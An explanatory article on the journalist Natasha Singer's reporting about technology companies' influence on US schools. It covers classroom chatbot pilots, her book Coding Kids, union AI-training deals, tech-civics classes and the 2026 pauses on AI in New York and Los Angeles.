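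The companies were meanwhile promoting AI education in schools. Singer told *The Daily* that Microsoft had announced $4 billion in AI technology and training for schools and community colleges, and that Google had committed $1 billion to a similar effort. The AFT, a teachers' union, had agreed that summer to let AI companies pay for teacher training. When the host asked if it was 2010 all over again, Singer said, "Exactly." Code.org also turned to AI. When its co-founder Cameron Wilson stepped back in February 2026, he wrote that AI "changes and upends computer science as a discipline," according to Slashdot's *Code.org President Steps Down Citing 'Upending' of CS By AI*.

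### Chatbots in class

Singer had been covering AI in classrooms since at least 2023, when she reported on a chatbot tutor being tested in Newark, New Jersey. The tutor came from Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons. In 2025, the Miami-Dade County schools, the country's third-largest district, released Google's chatbot Gemini to more than 100,000 high school students.

The district's technology staff compared chatbots from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and spent months saying awful things to them to see how they would respond, Singer said in PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026). After choosing Gemini, the district trained more than 1,000 teachers. Singer sat in on some sessions and then visited an English class.

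The students were reading *Oedipus Rex* and had to write a few paragraphs arguing either that people have free will or that destiny rules them. Their teacher had asked Gemini to check whether the writing had a strong thesis sentence, evidence that supported it, and a concluding sentence.

Students put their drafts into Gemini and got immediate feedback. Some got the response that they had covered everything, and others that their evidence did not support their thesis or that they had one piece of evidence and needed three. The feedback did not cover style or word choice because the teacher had not asked about them. The students then revised their essays and handed them in.

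The teacher told Singer that she would still read every essay, and would also check the Gemini chatbot's feedback and whether it had helped. Gemini gave students a first response during the lesson, which a teacher with five classes of 30 could not do for 150 essays.

It probably matters whether students do their own work before or after they turn to a chatbot. Singer told *Fresh Air* about a study, funded by Microsoft and carried out with Cambridge University Press, in which students who used a chatbot to help with a reading passage understood and remembered less than students who took notes by hand. In Miami, students had to produce an argument before they gave it to the chatbot. But one visit to a class early in the program isn't enough to tell whether anyone's writing improved, and Singer says nobody yet knows which uses will turn out well.

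She contrasts Miami with Los Angeles, the second-largest district, which hired a startup to build a chatbot called Ed. It was supposed to direct students to the right resources and let parents check that their children were on track. The district launched Ed with great fanfare, but the job soon proved too big for the startup. There were questions about how the company handled students' personal information, and the Justice Department brought charges of defrauding its investors.

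Los Angeles had had a similar episode before. Its schools superintendent, John Deasy, resigned after questions about his relationship with Apple and Pearson over a huge iPad program that began in 2013. Singer does not know why the district later chose a company with no track record when it could have used Gemini or a Microsoft product.

Miami-Dade's caution looks wiser, but it also gave Google another 100,000 young users. A district that vets its suppliers carefully is likely to end up with one of the largest companies, because established companies can add a chatbot to programs the district already runs and have the staff and money to get through months of testing.

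## Coding Kids and her present role, 2026

Singer still covers educational technology for the *Times*. She has watched the tech industry's efforts in schools since 2013, according to *Should parents be wary of Silicon Valley's influence in schools?* (Larkin, 2026), a Harvard Gazette interview published on October 20. In June, NCTE said she was covering the push by companies such as Google and OpenAI to get AI tools into schools, and the work of teachers who want students to ask deeper questions about how those tools affect society.

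She told Hendrix that she likes to reach a school at seven in the morning, before the bell, and stay all day. If you see only the one class that is using AI, she said, "you don't understand anything about what's happening."

Her book, *Coding Kids: Big Tech's Battle to Remake Public Schools*, came out on September 8. Its main story is the rise of Code.org, the industry-funded nonprofit that campaigned for coding in schools. Singer also profiles teachers who want computing classes to cover the power of technology companies as well as algorithms and apps, according to the publisher's description in NetGalley's *Coding Kids* (2026), a page for early reviewers.

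### From state law to the laptop

Singer argues that a few very large technology companies now influence almost everything that schools buy and teach. For the book, she interviewed more than 100 people in education and the technology industry and reviewed hundreds of school, government and corporate documents. The *Times* ran an adapted excerpt on August 23. The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn* summarizes the excerpt.

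Singer told Larkin that some companies have lobbied from state to state for laws promoting computer science or AI, and that some have held seats on the state committees that decide what a computer science course should cover. Companies also write courses. Apple offers a free Advanced Placement (college-level) curriculum for high school students that teaches Swift, its programming language for iPhone apps, and Microsoft has a competing course built around its video game Minecraft. Singer points out that there is no Raytheon physics course or Pfizer biology course.

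The companies also supply the equipment. Chromebooks made up 59 percent of the mobile devices shipped to American schools in 2025, about the same share as in 2016. Teachers set assignments in Google Classroom and pupils write them in Google Docs, so Singer calls the companies "essentially utilities." This makes it hard for new companies to enter the market. OpenAI has let teachers in some districts use a school version of ChatGPT free for about the first year, and Anthropic announced online lessons for teachers shortly before the book came out.

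The Computer Science Teachers Association's biggest donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Bryan Twarek, a vice president of the association, said that industry doesn't drive what schools teach in other subjects and probably shouldn't.

This is good evidence that the companies are present at every stage, but weaker evidence about what children end up learning. A free Apple course matters only where a school adopts it, and a state committee can ignore a company representative's advice. The Idaho law that Singer found in 2017 is stronger evidence because the industry's interest made it into the final text, which tied computer science teaching to "the needs of industry."

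Singer traces the pattern back to Steve Jobs. In the early 1980s he wanted to put an Apple computer in every American school, but Apple was still too small to afford to give so many away. Jobs went to Washington to lobby for a tax break, in a campaign he called Kids Can't Wait. Congress did not pass the tax break, but California did. Singer told Fresh Air that in 1982 Apple donated an Apple IIe to nearly every school in the state. The computers brought a new subject, computer literacy, into schools.

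Singer thinks Jobs meant it, since he had come to love computers at a young age. But he also wanted to sell computers to families, and a child who used one in class might ask for one at home. She sees the same calculation today. A pupil with a school MacBook may want an iPhone as a first phone, then subscribe to Apple Music, and eventually buy Apple laptops for a whole household. American schools spend more than $30 billion a year on hardware and software, but in her view the long-term profit lies in those later sales.

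That is plausible, though families have plenty of other reasons to buy iPhones. Singer is more cautious about what the companies got from the coding campaign. She told Fresh Air that the companies mainly gained goodwill, and that she doesn't know how much the campaign helped them hire.

### The union's deal with the AI companies

In the summer of 2025, Singer joined about 200 teachers in a conference hall in downtown Manhattan. Microsoft representatives had the teachers practice using the company's Copilot chatbot to write e-mails to parents and customize lesson plans, and showed them a video featuring a cute Minecraft duck. The session reminded Singer of the seminars drug companies organized for doctors when she was a health reporter. Adriane Fugh-Berman, the Georgetown professor who had analyzed Wyeth's ghostwritten papers, told her that industry funds what helps industry.

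Teachers choose software for their pupils much as doctors choose drugs for their patients, so a company that wins over one teacher or doctor can reach everyone that person serves. The comparison with the Wyeth affair is weaker, because Wyeth hid its role in the journal articles, while the Manhattan teachers knew whose product they were trying.

Singer also wrote that many parents would probably object if Exxon Mobil wrote their children's environmental science curriculum or Purdue Pharma trained the biology teachers. In the book she calls schools' willingness to make an exception for technology "tech exceptionalism." Downes (2026) replied in *NYTimes*, a comment on the excerpt in his online learning newsletter, that other industries do influence teaching in exactly this way. He gave examples from environmental programs, medicine, foreign policy, book fairs and cooking, and called it misleading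 to suggest that only a few technology giants do it. Some of his examples concern universities, where the students are adults. If he is right about the rest, technology companies are less exceptional than Singer suggests, but that does not justify what they do.

The day after the Manhattan workshop, in July 2025, the AFT announced a National Academy for AI Instruction to train teachers. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put up $23 million. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, said children were already using chatbots, so teachers had to catch up. She also said the tools could save teachers time on e-mails and lesson plans, leaving them more time with their pupils, and that the union would have a say while the companies were developing their products.

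Some union members felt that Weingarten had grown too close to Big Tech. A few teachers and professors warned publicly that chatbots could undermine the profession by taking over core tasks such as marking. Lois Weiner, a retired education professor and union member, told Singer, "We aren't sitting at the table. We're the meal." When Singer asked about the conflict of interest, Weingarten acknowledged that some of the companies were seeking profit and that they and the union had "two fundamentally different goals."

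Singer thought the training she saw was useful. Teachers learned about privacy and security, and used an app called Suno to generate songs as learning aids. But she told PBS that the training was "very tool and machine focused" and left out the hard questions teachers would want students to ask about AI.

In 2026, less than a year after the agreement, Weingarten told an audience at the National Press Club in Washington that she had mistaken technology that keeps children hooked for technology that would improve their learning. She worried about chatbots that befriend children, and she urged elementary schools not to use AI with pupils.

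Singer attributes the change partly to politics. She calls Weingarten "a very savvy politician" and notes that the public mood had turned, with communities fighting data centers and parents suing AI companies over the suicides of children who had confided in chatbots. Weingarten also had doubts about the tools' effect on pupils' thinking. She still wants teachers to master AI, so she has not rejected the idea behind the training. But the companies paying for it presumably hope that pupils will follow their teachers in using AI, and Weingarten now opposes that in elementary schools.

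### AI literacy and tech civics

On PBS, Singer described a series of promises the industry has made to schools over the past 10 to 15 years. It first said that a laptop or tablet for every child would transform education and teach valuable career skills, then said the same of YouTube and social media, then of coding, and now of chatbots. The earlier promises "didn't exactly pan out," she said, although research has shown gains from a few apps that adapt lessons to each child.

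She made the same point to Greg Toppo of the education news site The 74 in September. Slashdot's *Journalist Calls Out 'Collective Amnesia' of Schools' Romance With Big Tech* (2026) quotes her as saying that schools are in "the sixth or eighth cycle of this" and should ask questions about AI based on what happened in the earlier ones. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence before buying, but it doesn't show that AI will fail, since a chatbot can do many things that a Chromebook could not.

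The federal government is encouraging the current cycle. An April 2025 White House order called for schools to teach AI from kindergarten through 12th grade and to integrate it into every subject, and companies including Google, Amazon and Meta pledged money, training or products. At a meeting of the White House task force on AI education, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was offering its best AI tools to every high school student and teacher in the country. Singer responded on Fresh Air, "It is a product. It is not a learning tool." That distinction is too simple, because a textbook is both a product and a learning tool, as was Gemini in the Miami English class she had visited.

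Technology companies tell Singer that every child must have AI literacy, but when she asks what that means, they sometimes say it means learning to use their own chatbot. She calls this a very narrow way of thinking about AI. She wants students to learn also where the tools come from, who made them, who profits and what biases they have. She also objects to the marketing message that teachers should prepare children for an "AI-driven" or "AI-first" future, because nobody has asked the children whether they want one.

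This broader teaching is called tech civics, or technology civics. Alicia Streight, a middle school math teacher in Oakland, California, holds a weekly class in which pupils examine inventions in their lives, from TikTok to meat substitutes to ChatGPT. They ask who built each one, who profits from it and how it will affect them in ten years.

Singer saw something similar at a charter school in New Jersey. Two high school teachers had noticed that their 12th graders all used AI but knew nothing about it. They wanted the students to learn before graduating, for example, that software might reject their job applications before any person read them. In February they started a class that they presented as a sort of driver's license for AI, meant to keep students in control of the technology. Students listed all the apps and AI tools they used, and worked out when they were making active choices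 and when the software was steering them toward something else to look at. Singer said they realized how much of their autonomy they had given away and wanted it back. That is encouraging, but she visited when the class had only just begun, and students who want their autonomy back may still find it hard to put down their phones.

Singer told PBS that most high school students already use AI in their own lives, to count the calories in a salad or look up a capital city, and that it would be "problematic" not to teach them about it. She has reported on parents' demands for a moratorium on AI in schools without endorsing one.

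Estonia has taken another approach to students' use of AI. A poll there found that most high school students were using ordinary commercial chatbots, so the government asked OpenAI to make one for its high schools that works in Estonian and responds to students' questions with questions of its own. If a student asks for the plot of *The Catcher in the Rye*, the chatbot might ask what they think motivates Holden Caulfield.

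Some Estonian students don't want to use AI at all, and others find the chatbot ridiculous. If they ask how to build a birdhouse, it might respond by asking how they think they could build one. Researchers at an Estonian university and at Stanford are studying whether students can and do use the chatbot, and will eventually study how it affects learning. The education minister told Singer that Estonia would never try it with children under 13, and that schools should not use off-the-shelf chatbots with children.

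### What the studies can settle

Singer says nobody yet knows which classroom uses of AI will turn out well, but she is sometimes more definite. On PBS, she said studies were showing that handing over thinking, research and writing to AI would hinder children's critical thinking and could impede learning.

She has cited two studies backed by Microsoft. In the first, with Carnegie Mellon University, researchers found that leaving tasks such as research and writing to chatbots hindered white-collar workers' critical thinking. The workers were left checking the chatbot's work and smoothing out its prose. These adults had presumably learned to research and write long before, so the study is only indirect evidence about children. It could understate the danger to them, since a child may never acquire those skills.

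The second is the Cambridge University Press experiment in which taking notes by hand worked better than using a chatbot. It is stronger evidence about schools because the researchers randomly assigned students to the two methods. But the students used the chatbot to summarize their reading, so the result may not hold for other uses.

The wider research fits Singer's caution better than her more definite remarks. In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, Meltzer (2026) reported on a November research review, which found that AI tools can save teachers time and help them give better feedback, but that evidence of pupils learning more is harder to find. Pupils can also lose motivation when they know that a teacher used AI. Singer has a related worry about "bots talking to bots," where teachers use AI to create and grade assignments and students use it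 to complete them.

### Replies and reviews

Technology executives talk to Singer, though she told Fresh Air that some find her too critical. For the book, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated his argument that companies were filling a gap that public schools had left. Maggie Johnson, who runs Google's charitable arm, made a similar case and said Google had supplied free coding materials to millions of underserved students. Both have a point about access, since a school with no computer science teacher may have had no better offer. But neither addresses Singer's main complaint that whoever pays for a subject also gets to shape it.

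Casap challenges the wider backlash in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an October opinion piece for EdSurge that opposes blanket bans on classroom AI but does not respond to Singer. His example is New Mexico, which has been under a court order since 2018 to improve education for its most underserved students. In 2025 the state turned to Amira, a company whose AI software screens children's reading, and in July 2026 officials had to defend the program to lawmakers. Casap fears that bans would deprive children of early help with reading. This is a strong argument against banning all classroom AI, but a much weaker one for giving children a general-purpose chatbot. Singer's position allows for a reading screener if someone has shown that it works.

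The book came with promotional endorsements from well-known critics of the technology industry, including the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who wrote that the companies had used "the Big Pharma playbook." The technology scholar danah boyd went further than Singer, writing that children are not the ones who benefit from the push for every student to study computer science. Singer thinks the subject belongs in schools.

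The notice of an August review, in Situational Intelligence's *Learning to love the machine* (2026), summarizes *Coding Kids* as arguing that the crusade for coding "is more self-interested than it first appears." The 74 drew much the same lesson, that Silicon Valley "isn't especially altruistic." According to Slashdot, one Amazon reader who had received a free copy in exchange for a review mistook the book for a programming guide and recommended it to grandparents.

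### The restrictions of September 2026

The book appeared just as the two largest American school districts were restricting AI. On September 2, New York City paused generative AI for nearly 600,000 pupils, according to BetaNYC's *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026). The policy bans AI in elementary and middle schools and limits digital devices. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium the same day for all of its estimated 378,000 students, according to Tech Policy Press' *Across the US School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*. The Los Angeles district had already agreed to stop issuing iPads and Chromebooks to pupils in first grade and below.

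BetaNYC credits parents' organizing with forcing New York's decision. Thousands of parents had signed a petition for a pause, and more than half of the City Council had asked for one lasting several years. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reports that one of the organizers, Kelly Clancy, had joined with other parents in 2025 after her fourth-grade son told her that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing the books in his classroom. In late August, a week and a half before classes, city officials had frozen the software teachers normally use while they worked out the rules, according to Scientific American's *The backlash against screens in schools is escalating*. *Coding Kids* went on sale six days after the city announced its decision.

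Singer sees the parents' campaign as part of a broader distrust of technology companies, which Meta's settlement with the states over harm to children had just reinforced. She says parents do not want their children to be guinea pigs and want proof that AI helps before schools use it. But The Next Web noted in August that nobody had published evidence that caps on screen time improve results either.

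Keierleber reported on December 2 that Microsoft had responded to the pressure with new safety and privacy commitments for AI in schools. New York was meanwhile in a standoff with Google, whose search engine has AI built in. In *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?*, Zimmer (2026) reported on December 3 that, three months after the city banned AI from its classrooms, schools were using workarounds to block Google's AI on pupils' devices and officials were considering other search engines.
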